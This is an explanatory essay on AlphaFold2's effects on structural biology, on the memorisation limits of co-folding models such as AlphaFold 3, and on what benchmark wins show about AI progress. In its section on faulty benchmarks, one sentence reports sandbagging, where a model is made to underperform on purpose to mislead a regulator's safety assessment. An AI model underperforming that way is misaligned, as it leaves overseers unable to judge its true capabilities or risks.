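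The bigger change was in how laboratories solved structures. Before AlphaFold2, crystallographers who used molecular replacement, the technique that solved target T1100, nearly always took their starting model from a related protein in the PDB. As a rule of thumb, at least 30 per cent of the two proteins' amino acids had to match. Hill and Stein compared how often crystallographers used the technique before and after the release:

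| Match with the closest solved protein | Used molecular replacement before July 2021 | Increase afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Just under 50% | 21 points |
| Up to 33% | Over 70% | 12 points |
| Over 33% | About 90% or more | 5 to 7 points |

The increase was largest for proteins without a close relative, as we would expect if AlphaFold2 caused it. Crystallographers who use molecular replacement usually record their starting model in the PDB, so these records provide a more direct check. By early 2024, less than four years after an AlphaFold2 model rescued the work on T1100, more than half of those working on proteins without a close relative named a model from AlphaFold2, compared with about 10 per cent of those whose protein had a close relative.

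Many structural biologists think experiments remain necessary because a prediction typically shows a protein in one default shape, while an experiment can show the shape it takes when it binds a particular drug or partner. Hill and Stein also consider the possibility that specialists, many of them with permanent jobs, keep doing experiments because they prefer the work they trained for, even if it now adds little.

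Mohnen and Gans provide some evidence for the biologists' view. After 2021, well-predicted proteins gained more new structures than poorly predicted ones, and the difference was clearest for structures that showed a new shape or a bound molecule. Laboratories seem to have used the predictions as a starting point for studying what the predictions don't show. Habit alone wouldn't explain why this work grew fastest on the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts best.

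### More papers on proteins without a known structure

Many more biologists use protein structures than solve them. Andrea Pauli's team, for example, studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team had found that fertilisation depends on Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the egg, but didn't know how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that Bouncer recognises. They confirmed this in the laboratory and published the finding in 2024.

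To find out whether such cases had a measurable effect overall, Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators read papers and link them to the relevant proteins. In July 2021, about 92 per cent of these proteins had no experimental structure. Researchers learned little new from predictions for the other 8 per cent, which already had one.

Hill and Stein used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. Here is an invented example:

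| Proteins | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | After ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already solved | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
| Previously unsolved | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |

relative change = 0.72 ÷ 0.60 − 1 = 20 per cent

Papers on unsolved proteins declined in this example, but the method still gives an increase of 20 per cent. That result depends on the assumption that, without AlphaFold2, these papers would have declined as steeply as papers on solved proteins, to 60 a year.

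This comparison divides the two changes. Many studies subtract them instead, but that would make little sense here because solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. There is no reason to expect both groups to gain or lose the same number of papers.

In Hill and Stein's data, the yearly number of recorded papers fell after 2021 by nearly 40 per cent for solved proteins and by 23 to 29 per cent for unsolved ones. Papers on unsolved proteins therefore increased by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins. Part of the overall fall may be because curators hadn't yet processed recent papers. If they processed papers on unfamiliar proteins sooner, the estimate of the relative increase would be too high. The study is evidence that researchers' attention moved towards unsolved proteins, but it doesn't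 show that protein research grew.

Other results make AlphaFold2 a likely cause. The two groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020, then diverged, and by 2024 the relative increase had reached 35 to 40 per cent. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold2 than papers on solved ones. The estimated increase shrinks to 7 to 17 per cent if a protein counts as solved when even a fairly distant relative has a known structure, but chance still can't easily explain it.

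Hill and Stein also compared short unsolved proteins on either side of 15 amino acids, the minimum chain length for which DeepMind made predictions. Research on the proteins with predictions grew more, but the plausible range for the 2024 effect was 2 to 200 times. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the main result but gives almost no information about its size.

### No clear rise in early drug research

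In 2020 Andrei Lupas predicted that AlphaFold2 would "change everything", including medicine, research and bioengineering. New drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to reach patients, so it is too early to measure AlphaFold2's effect by counting approvals. Hill and Stein studied a much earlier step, in which researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. The public database ChEMBL collects the results of these tests, mainly from published papers.

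They again compared solved and unsolved proteins, but found no clear difference this time. Tests on unsolved proteins rose by about 2 per cent relative to tests on solved ones, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a 22 per cent fall to about a 34 per cent rise, so the comparison could have missed an increase as large as the one in basic research. ChEMBL also leaves out the many tests that drug companies never publish.

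If early drug research didn't change, this may be because laboratories had already solved the structures of the most promising drug targets. Hill and Stein doubt this. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them.

A structure alone probably isn't enough to start a drug project. Researchers also need evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. For example, researchers had shown that HIV could not multiply without an enzyme called protease before anyone solved the enzyme's structure in 1989. Drug designers then used its shape to make molecules that block it, and US regulators approved the first of these, saquinavir, in 1995. Those six years from structure to approval were unusually quick because of the AIDS emergency.

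Researchers have yet to do the basic biological research on many of the proteins in AlphaFold2's database, though some of it may be coming. By 2024, papers on the role of previously unsolved proteins in disease had increased by at least 60 per cent relative to those on solved proteins. Hill and Stein call their explanation speculative, and testing it will take several more years of data.

### Did experiments move towards unfamiliar proteins?

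Laboratories could change which proteins they study even if the number of experimental structures stays steady. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a change and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) tracked 245,396 structures in the PDB. They grouped proteins whose sequences matched by at least 70 per cent, and counted a structure as novel if the PDB had held none from the same group a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2's release, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then levelled off, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend.

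The change appeared mainly among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence. Papers that cited AlphaFold2 studied 38 per cent more novel proteins than other papers from the same period, which showed no clear break in the trend. Sun and colleagues also found that structures from the citing papers agreed less well with the X-ray measurements. This difference disappeared among structures with equally sharp data, which suggests that researchers were using AlphaFold2 on harder proteins rather than working carelessly.

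Mohnen and Gans used difference-in-differences, but with a sliding scale instead of two groups. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold2 predicts with a pLDDT of at least 70, then asked whether well-covered proteins gained more experimental structures after the release. Their estimates compare full coverage with none:

| Experimental structures | Effect of full coverage |
| --- | --- |
| All | 41% more |
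| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | 64% more |
| First structures of unsolved proteins | No increase (estimate: 31% fewer) |

Few proteins have no coverage, so these percentages exaggerate the practical difference. Comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter, the increases were 14 per cent for all structures and 21 per cent for further structures. Mohnen and Gans also warn that the number of first structures of well-covered proteins had begun to decline before AlphaFold2, so AlphaFold2 can't be responsible for the whole fall. The first structures that laboratories produced tended to be of proteins with close relatives whose structures were already solved, and entirely new folds became rarer.

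The studies reach different results partly because they make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its past, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another. If AlphaFold2 had encouraged work on every unfamiliar protein equally, only Sun and colleagues would have detected it. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues found the change specifically among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no rise in first structures.

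It is still unclear whether AlphaFold2 drew experiments towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them, because each study's evidence on this question has a weakness. The declining trend in Sun and colleagues' data might have levelled off anyway, for instance as laboratories reopened after the pandemic. Mohnen and Gans's estimate for first structures failed one of their own checks, because they also found a similar decline when they pretended that AlphaFold2 had arrived in 2016.

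The choice of proteins also affects future prediction programs, because they will be trained on the structures that laboratories produce now. Mohnen and Gans argue that more data on familiar proteins will help those programs predict how proteins move and bind drugs, but will do less to improve their predictions of unfamiliar folds. An individual laboratory has little reason to consider this when choosing its next protein.

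The evidence is more favourable for research that uses structures. Sun and colleagues examined 248,191 papers that a language model classified as using structural knowledge. By 2025, the share of these papers about genes whose proteins had no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. This agrees with Hill and Stein's result, although the two studies used different papers and different ways of linking them to proteins.

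### Large gains among users and a flat total

The largest claims about productivity come from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab study of individual researchers. It found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biology research. Google DeepMind supported the study financially, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

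The increase of 45 to 49 per cent counts all experimental structures, including those of familiar proteins, although Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as an increase of over 40 per cent in "novel experimental protein structures". Ampudia Vicente and Richardson measured novelty separately and found that users' structures tended to be less like known ones.

An increase this large among users can still leave the total almost flat. Suppose 100 laboratories each deposit ten structures a year, or 1,000 in total. If 20 of them adopt AlphaFold2 and produce 45 per cent more, they add 90 structures, and the total rises by only 9 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in Hill and Stein's quarterly counts. If the other 80 laboratories each lost about one structure to competition for microscope time, the total would rise by only about 1 per cent.

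The users might also have become more productive without AlphaFold2. A new grant, for example, can let a laboratory hire people, try new software and solve more structures during the same period. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that differences in money or plans could remain. They also found smaller increases in the number of structures among people who had adopted other important new methods in structural biology. That makes it less likely that the kind of researcher who tries new tools explains the whole difference.

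Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold2 successfully, so differences between users and non-users may partly reflect who the users were. Yu compared all structural biologists, whether or not they used AlphaFold2, with life scientists in other fields. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but their new projects received 10 per cent more citations and they published 4 per cent more in high-impact journals.

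The gap between highly cited and less-cited researchers also widened. Lead authors on protein structure papers became more experienced on average, which may mean newcomers are finding it harder to lead such work. A free database gives everyone the same predictions, but established laboratories are apparently better at turning them into prominent papers.

Citations are also an imperfect way to identify AlphaFold2's users, because a paper can cite it without using it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson treat a past citation as a sign of continuing influence, and admit that this probably overstates how much people use AlphaFold2. They found nearly 41,000 papers that cited its core papers directly, and about a third of these didn't draw on it for their methods. Most of the more than 200,000 papers that Google DeepMind says "incorporated elements" of AlphaFold2 must therefore be linked to it indirectly,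 for example by citing other papers that cited it.

Citations can also undercount use. A biologist who checks a predicted structure before planning an experiment may never mention it, and companies often publish nothing. In Hill and Stein's data, about 2 per cent of papers on proteins cited AlphaFold2 in 2024. That is far more than for almost any other scientific paper, but it seems low for a resource that covers nearly every protein those papers discuss. The starting models that crystallographers record in the PDB are better evidence because they show how someone used a prediction.

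### What happened to CASP and the AlphaFold team

CASP and the AlphaFold team have been less secure than the research that grew out of their work. CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health ended in 2025, and DeepMind made a one-time gift to the contest. The organisers later published rules for a 2026 round, but one gift doesn't replace a regular grant. The contest has also now accepted money from its most famous entrant, although its blind design limits the harm this could do.

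In July 2026, news emerged that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Biologists can keep using AlphaFold2 without the team, because the code is public and the predictions are already in the database. But the team's rivals and successors will still need an independent test of new methods, and funding for CASP, which provides one, is now less certain.

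## What did AlphaFold2 leave unsolved?

In 2020 John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the structure prediction problem. In August 2026 he told Randolph that there is still "a whole string of these problems" that "certainly aren't fully solved yet". The statements are compatible because in 2020 he meant the final shape of a single protein chain, and in 2026 he meant proteins that work in groups, change shape or bind other molecules.

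Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected to the word "solved" within days of the 2020 announcement. He wrote that only about two-thirds of AlphaFold2's predictions were comparable to experiment, and that nobody could have known which ones until the experimental structures were available. He compared this to a satnav that was 67 per cent accurate, but deleted the comparison on 12 December, explaining that GDT_TS broadly tracks how closely a prediction matches the experiment. He also recommended AlQuraishi's assessment, which treats AlphaFold2 as a solution to a carefully defined problem.

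Curry's correction doesn't quite answer his objection, because assessors need the experimental structure to calculate GDT_TS. A better answer is pLDDT, the confidence score AlphaFold2 gives with each prediction. Curry kept his other objections. He thought drug designers needed atoms placed to within about 0.3 Å, compared with DeepMind's average error of 1.6 Å, and he noted that AlphaFold2 could not yet reliably predict proteins that belong to a complex.

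### Where a chain ends up and how it gets there

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape, but not how the chain folds into it. A caption in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) nonetheless credits AI with recently solving how the chain folds. AlphaFold2 learned from finished structures in the PDB, not from observations of chains as they fold. Its structure module also allows breaks in the chain while it computes a structure, which don't occur in a real protein. The intermediate structures that Jumper and colleagues extracted therefore show how the network reached its answer, and there is no reason to expect a protein in a cell to take the same route.

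How a protein folds matters in medicine because faulty folding contributes to diseases such as Alzheimer's and cystic fibrosis. Knowing a protein's correct final structure doesn't explain why some copies never reach it.

### Single chains have little room left

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) give the organisers' account of the 2024 round, CASP16, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They compared the best scores that any group achieved on each single-chain target in the last three rounds. The median of these scores passed 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly moved in 2024. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), no group stood out in 2022, and most of the leaders used AlphaFold2 in some way.

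Kryshtafovych and colleagues think scores have stopped rising because the experimental structures aren't exact enough to allow closer agreement. Nearly all the leading methods build on AlphaFold, so a shared weakness could also cause a plateau. But the number of badly predicted targets kept falling while the top scores stayed the same, as we would expect if the experiments set the limit. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also call single-chain prediction "largely solved" and see barely any room to improve backbone predictions.

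Most of the remaining failures involve large proteins. Of the 21 units on which even the best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from targets with at least 500 amino acids. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found that most groups were also still poor at ranking their own predictions.

### Complexes improved in 2022

Many proteins work only when several chains fit together. CASP scores these complexes by the contacts between chains. If *P* is the share of predicted contacts that are real and *R* is the share of real contacts that the prediction includes, then

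interface contact score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose two chains touch at 50 places and a model predicts 40 contacts, 36 of them correct. Then *P* is 0.9, *R* is 0.72 and the score is 0.8.

Scores for protein complexes rose sharply at CASP15 in 2022, after other groups had adapted DeepMind's methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the whole jump to AlphaFold-style deep learning. In 2024 the best predictions for 40 complexes had a median score of about 0.8, a little higher than in 2022, though the targets may have been slightly easier. The organisers think experimental error would allow scores above 0.8, but nobody has measured the limit.

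These scores also depend on the entrant knowing how many copies of each chain the complex contains. Biologists often don't know this, so in 2024 CASP first withheld the information. Many groups worked it out for about 70 per cent of the targets, usually from related complexes.

Antibodies bound to their targets were the hardest complexes. An antibody has no shared evolutionary history with the molecule it binds, so no matching mutations show where the two touch. Trying more candidate structures sometimes helps. The group that did best on these targets in 2024 used a conventional physics-based program to generate varied starting positions, then refined them with versions of AlphaFold. It still scored poorly on three of the eight targets.

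### RNA has too few known structures

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, also folds into shapes that affect what it does. CASP's organizers added it in 2022, hoping that methods developed for proteins would transfer. In 2024, when there were 42 RNA targets, those methods still hadn't transferred. Almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available as a template, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

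The predictions were usually right about the standard base pairs, which form the double-helix sections, but did badly on the unusual pairs. In one target, R1205, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs in the experimental structure and added one that wasn't there.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA structure prediction lags behind protein prediction mainly because there are too few known RNA structures to learn from. The PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and each is expensive to produce. RNA structure may also be harder to predict, but that will be difficult to tell until more structures are available.

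### Moving shapes and mutations

Many proteins have several functional shapes, and some regions never settle into any, although Anfinsen's view of folding was that each sequence has one. AlphaFold2 had already had trouble with this variability in 2020, on the transporter LmrP.

In 2024 CASP had ten targets with two or more distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one prediction showed a previously unknown shape with high accuracy. The target was a porin, a barrel-shaped protein whose strands bend inwards to grip another molecule. Even so, the programs may have had a template, because the PDB already held distant relatives in the same shape.

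Another test used a flexible link of six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Entrants could submit up to 1,000 shapes and say how often the link takes each one. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory measurement.

Predicting the effect of a mutation is difficult for a related reason. Changing one amino acid out of 300 hardly alters the alignment AlphaFold2 depends on, so its prediction may hardly change either, even if the real protein no longer works. There are exceptions, as in 2022, when several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two copies of a protein exchange parts.

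### AlphaFold 3 and drug binding

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand and call its position in the pocket a pose. AlphaFold2 predicted only the structures of proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict the structures of DNA, RNA and ligands. A user supplies the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, and the program predicts the structure of the two together. Researchers call this co-folding.

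For CASP16, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied 228 unpublished complexes of four proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it comfortably beat every entrant. Its median error was just over 1 Å, though some large failures raised the average to nearly 2 Å. Computational researchers usually count anything below 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would need about 1 Å, which AlphaFold 3 achieved for roughly half of the complexes. Their threshold is less strict than Curry's 0.3 Å, but it supports his general point.

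Entrants also had to predict how strongly each ligand binds. CASP measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of ligands:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

The best value was 0.42, which means that, ignoring ties, 71 per cent of the pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not improve their predictions, so errors in the poses can't have been the main problem.

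The CASP16 ligands were also fairly easy to predict, because the four proteins are well-known drug targets and the PDB already held complexes similar to many of those in the test. AlphaFold 3 might have done well by reproducing similar examples from its training data.

### How researchers test for memorisation

AlphaFold 3 was trained on PDB structures released up to 30 September 2021. Testing it on newer structures is not necessarily fair, because laboratories often release complexes that closely resemble old ones, such as a slightly altered drug bound in the same protein pocket.

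Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, therefore sorted the test cases by how familiar they were. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 complexes released after the cutoff. For each one, they searched the older PDB structures for the closest match:

similarity = pocket coverage × pose overlap

Pocket coverage is the share of the new pocket that the old one matches. Pose overlap measures how much of the same space the two ligands occupy with similar chemical features. If the old pocket covers 80 per cent of the new one and the ligands overlap by 50 per cent, the similarity is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand is within 2 Å of its true pose and the distances between ligand and protein are accurate.

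In tests, AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, all became less accurate as similarity to their training data fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* describes an almost linear decline to about 20 per cent success on the most novel poses.

An overall score hides this decline. In the version of the benchmark described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, only 603 of 2,073 complexes have a similarity below 50, and 76 of those are below 20. A model that got all 603 wrong and the rest right would still score 71 per cent.

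The unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder than the familiar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional docking program the correct protein structure and pocket and had it put the ligand back, and it did about equally well at every level of similarity. The co-folding models also usually got the protein right. AlphaFold 3 modelled the surroundings of the ligand well in 92 per cent of cases, yet often put the ligand in the wrong pose.

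A comparison with a crude copying method is more damaging. Škrinjar and colleagues copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex, fitted the new ligand to it and made small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this method came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when they judged only the ligand's position.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize ligand poses". The models succeeded on some unfamiliar complexes, but mostly with molecules that are common in the PDB, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes share. For more typical drug molecules, the evidence for memorisation is strong. The paper also cites tests in which researchers mutated a pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind, but the models still placed it there.

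### Objections and contrary evidence

Reviewers of the 2025 draft, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, pointed out that AlphaFold 3's developers had used some structures from after the cutoff to choose between versions of the model. This could have raised its scores a little, but it wouldn't explain why those scores are lower on unfamiliar complexes. The reviewers also asked for a comparison with docking, which the published paper includes.

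*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports more encouraging results. It tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on 557 ligands that bind to Mac1, a protein from the Covid-19 virus, using structures solved after the models' training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands within 2 Å, including some unlike those it had trained on. AlphaFold 3 put 94 per cent in roughly the right part of the pocket, compared with 83 per cent for a conventional docking program.

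So the models can do more than copy. But all 557 ligands bind to the same protein, so this tests only new molecules in one pocket. A company working on a protein that nobody has tried to drug faces a harder problem, closer to the unfamiliar cases in Runs N' Poses.

### Do newer models do better?

The developers of Protenix had themselves listed memorisation as a likely limitation. Others have tried more data, physical rules or new designs.

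Adding more data of the same kind did little to improve predictions for unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 PDB entries. This made more of the test complexes familiar, but Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on the unfamiliar ones. Another version, Boltz-1x, uses physical rules to steer its predictions away from impossible arrangements, such as overlapping atoms. This fixed most of those errors but did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar complexes. Markus Lill, who has studied whether such models learn physics, argues in the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics* that developers should build physical and chemical laws into the models themselves.

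*Pearl* (2025) reports that a model of the same name succeeded on 85.2 per cent of the full Runs N' Poses benchmark, against 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3. These figures count the best of five attempts, which a chemist couldn't identify without already knowing the answer. They also include complexes similar to the models' training data. Walters notes in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, another new model, still struggle with complexes unlike their training data.

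*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) covers only the least familiar complexes, those with a similarity below 20. It introduces SoupFold, a method its creators added to three existing models. One of these is ESMFold2, the open-source model behind a huge new atlas of predicted proteins. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) describe the atlas in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

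| Model | Correct, out of 90 ligands | With SoupFold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 (28.9%) | Not reported |
| ESMFold2 | 25 (27.8%) | 26 (28.9%) |
| Protenix | 19 (21.1%) | 23 (25.6%) |
| OpenDDE | 14 (15.6%) | 22 (24.4%) |

With only 90 ligands, chance could move any of these figures by about nine points, so the top three results are effectively tied. Two years after AlphaFold 3's release, open competitors matched it on these complexes but did not clearly beat it.

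The largest improvement comes from Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind launched. In February 2026 it announced a system called IsoDDE, which was correct on 50 per cent of the hardest Runs N' Poses cases, against roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3, according to Dubach. (AlphaFold 3's figure differs from the one in the table, probably because the cases or the scoring differ.) This is progress on the complexes where memorisation helps least, though the system still fails on half of them. IsoDDE is also proprietary, as Clinical Laboratory International notes, so academic researchers can't download it as they could AlphaFold2.

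More varied data might help open models catch up. OpenBind, a British-backed project, aims to produce 500,000 experimental protein–ligand structures in five years. In August 2026 it released its own model and 717 new structures, according to Colbert's *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (2026). OpenBind's first public benchmark covers a single viral enzyme. Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) reports that Pearl beat six other models on it. The example of Boltz-2 suggests that the variety of proteins and ligands will matter more than the number of structures.

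### The 2026 round

CASP wrote in its plans for the 2026 round, CASP17, that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau". Predictions for single protein chains levelled off mostly because they had little room left to improve. For RNA, molecules that change shape, and antibodies, progress slowed while predictions were still poor. The organisers therefore chose targets mainly from areas where deep learning had disappointed. Janani Durairaj, who helped create Runs N' Poses, is assessing the ligand predictions.

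The conference opened in Rome on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single chains, for complexes overall and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. The team also came first at working out how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer and selects from their candidate structures.

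Mao and Yang give the team's rankings but not its scores, so first place for immune complexes could mean that the team has largely overcome the difficulty with antibodies, or only that it did somewhat better than others on targets nobody predicted well.

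## When is a benchmark result a sign of wider progress?

Coming first at CASP shows that a team did better than its rivals, but not necessarily that it solved the problem. People often draw broader conclusions from a famous benchmark win, such as that programs now do the task well, that the winning method works on many other tasks, or that AI as a whole has advanced. One result can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

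### What evidence each claim needs

A score shows that programs do a task well only if it is high enough for the people who need the task done, on cases like theirs. How far the winner was ahead of the other entrants doesn't matter for this. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for telling irises apart, but that someone about to eat a wild mushroom may want 99 per cent or more.

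To show that a method works widely, we need results from other tasks, ideally ones its inventors didn't have in mind. It also helps to know which part of the winning system raised its score. *Position* warns that a higher score can combine the effects of data, computing power and size, and so reveal little about why a system works.

A claim about progress in AI as a whole needs the most evidence. The best evidence would be one system, or a family of similar ones, that gets better at many unrelated tasks at once, including tasks nobody built it for. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that inferring a general ability from test scores also requires a theory of that ability. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human intelligence for decades, but it is unclear how far those theories apply to machines.

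| Claim | AlexNet | AlphaFold2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs now do the task well | No, it got about one photograph in six wrong even with five guesses | Yes, for most single protein chains |
| The method works on many tasks | Strong evidence, mostly from 2013 onwards | Mixed: it helped with protein complexes by 2022, but not with RNA |
| AI as a whole has advanced | No direct evidence from the contest | Little direct evidence from the contest |

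AlexNet was much worse at its task than AlphaFold2 was at its own, but AlexNet's method turned out to be useful for far more tasks. The evidence for this came from later work such as R-CNN, not from AlexNet's 15.3 per cent error rate.

Neither system could do anything beyond its own kind of task. In hindsight AlexNet looks like the start of a general advance, partly because so much of later AI uses deep networks and partly because hardly anyone remembers the contest winners whose methods led nowhere. AlphaFold2 offers a little evidence of wider progress, but that evidence comes more from the way it adapted attention from language processing to proteins than from its score at CASP14.

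### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues take their title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are arbitrary (one contains only a carrot), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" has the same problem. Any dataset is finite, and somebody collected it at a particular time for a particular purpose, so it can't stand for a general ability.

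Their second example, after ImageNet, is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tests from 2018. Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to nine tasks, largely for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. The tasks were a reasonable collection of interesting problems, but nobody had derived them from an account of what understanding a language involves. ImageNet's pictures were also less varied than one might expect from their number. In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the photographs whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States and 1 per cent from China.

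People based large claims on these scores anyway. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE's tasks included judging whether one sentence followed from another and answering questions about short passages.

A finite test can support a broad conclusion if it samples fairly from a known population, as when an opinion poll of a thousand people describes millions of voters. Nobody has a list of all visual tasks from which to draw a fair sample, and this seems to be the strongest point in Raji and colleagues' argument. The argument is much weaker against CASP, where the task is specific and the test proteins are ones whose structures laboratories wanted to determine. Raji and colleagues themselves support benchmarks for concrete, well-defined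 tasks.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of further faults in benchmarks. Test questions may leak into training data, small differences in score may be noise, and companies have reasons to game the results. Most tests use text and are run only once, although people use AI systems repeatedly and alongside other software. Developers can also train a model to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which could mislead a regulator trying to find out whether the model is dangerous.

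The review is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not to how often it does. Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers, followed their citations and kept studies that mainly discuss problems with benchmarks, so a benchmark that worked well would rarely have appeared in their collection.

### The case for shared tests

Donoho (2023), a statistician, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that three research practices explain AI's rapid progress better than deep learning does: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and holding challenges with a public ranking. In a field that has all three, a researcher can repeat someone else's experiment within minutes, change it and post a new score. Others can then see what worked and build on it.

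On this view, AlexNet was a good method, but another could have taken its place. Donoho thinks that if a different method had won in 2012 and attracted the same billions of dollars, it would have improved in a similar way. He points out that earlier challenges led to programs that recognized faces, fingerprints and voices as well as humans do, without using deep learning. He also cites later work in which a network with a clearer mathematical basis matched AlexNet's gain.

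CASP is a partial test of Donoho's theory. From 2002 to 2016 it had shared data and a respected challenge, but overall progress largely stopped. Donoho could attribute this to a lack of shared code, and the jump in scores for protein complexes after DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code supports that explanation. But DeepMind developed AlphaFold2 before sharing that code, and the companies behind the leading general-purpose models of 2026 keep their code private. Open code seems to help an advance spread quickly, but it isn't necessary for making one.

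If Donoho is right, a series of benchmark wins mainly shows that a field is well organised. He rejects the idea that they reveal a mysterious general power emerging in AI.

Moritz Hardt also defends benchmarks but finds their success puzzling, because researchers broke the rules that were supposed to make benchmarks work. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and tested their models on it for years.

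He answers that the rankings carried over even though the scores did not. In *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, using noisy material from the web. They trained six important network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next. So researchers who chose a design for its ImageNet results would have chosen the same one using very different pictures.

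### Where the two sides disagree

Raji and colleagues ask whether a score measures a general ability, while Hardt asks whether a contest picks out better methods. A contest can pick out better methods even if its scores don't measure a general ability.

Researchers disagree about how well a good benchmark result predicts performance on other tasks. Raji and colleagues conclude that current benchmarking gives no meaningful measure of general capabilities. In a paper by Goldblum and colleagues, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that good performance on the standard benchmarks has served as a proxy for good performance on related problems. The evidence on ImageNet supports Wilson for photographs from the web, but it supports Raji and colleagues for medical and satellite images, where a better ImageNet score brought little or no improvement.

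The two sides are closer on language models. Hardt gives two reasons why rankings are less reliable than they were for ImageNet. First, developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice on each task before testing it. Second, researchers combine results from many tasks into one ranking, which is like combining votes in an election. Adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can change the order of the best ones.

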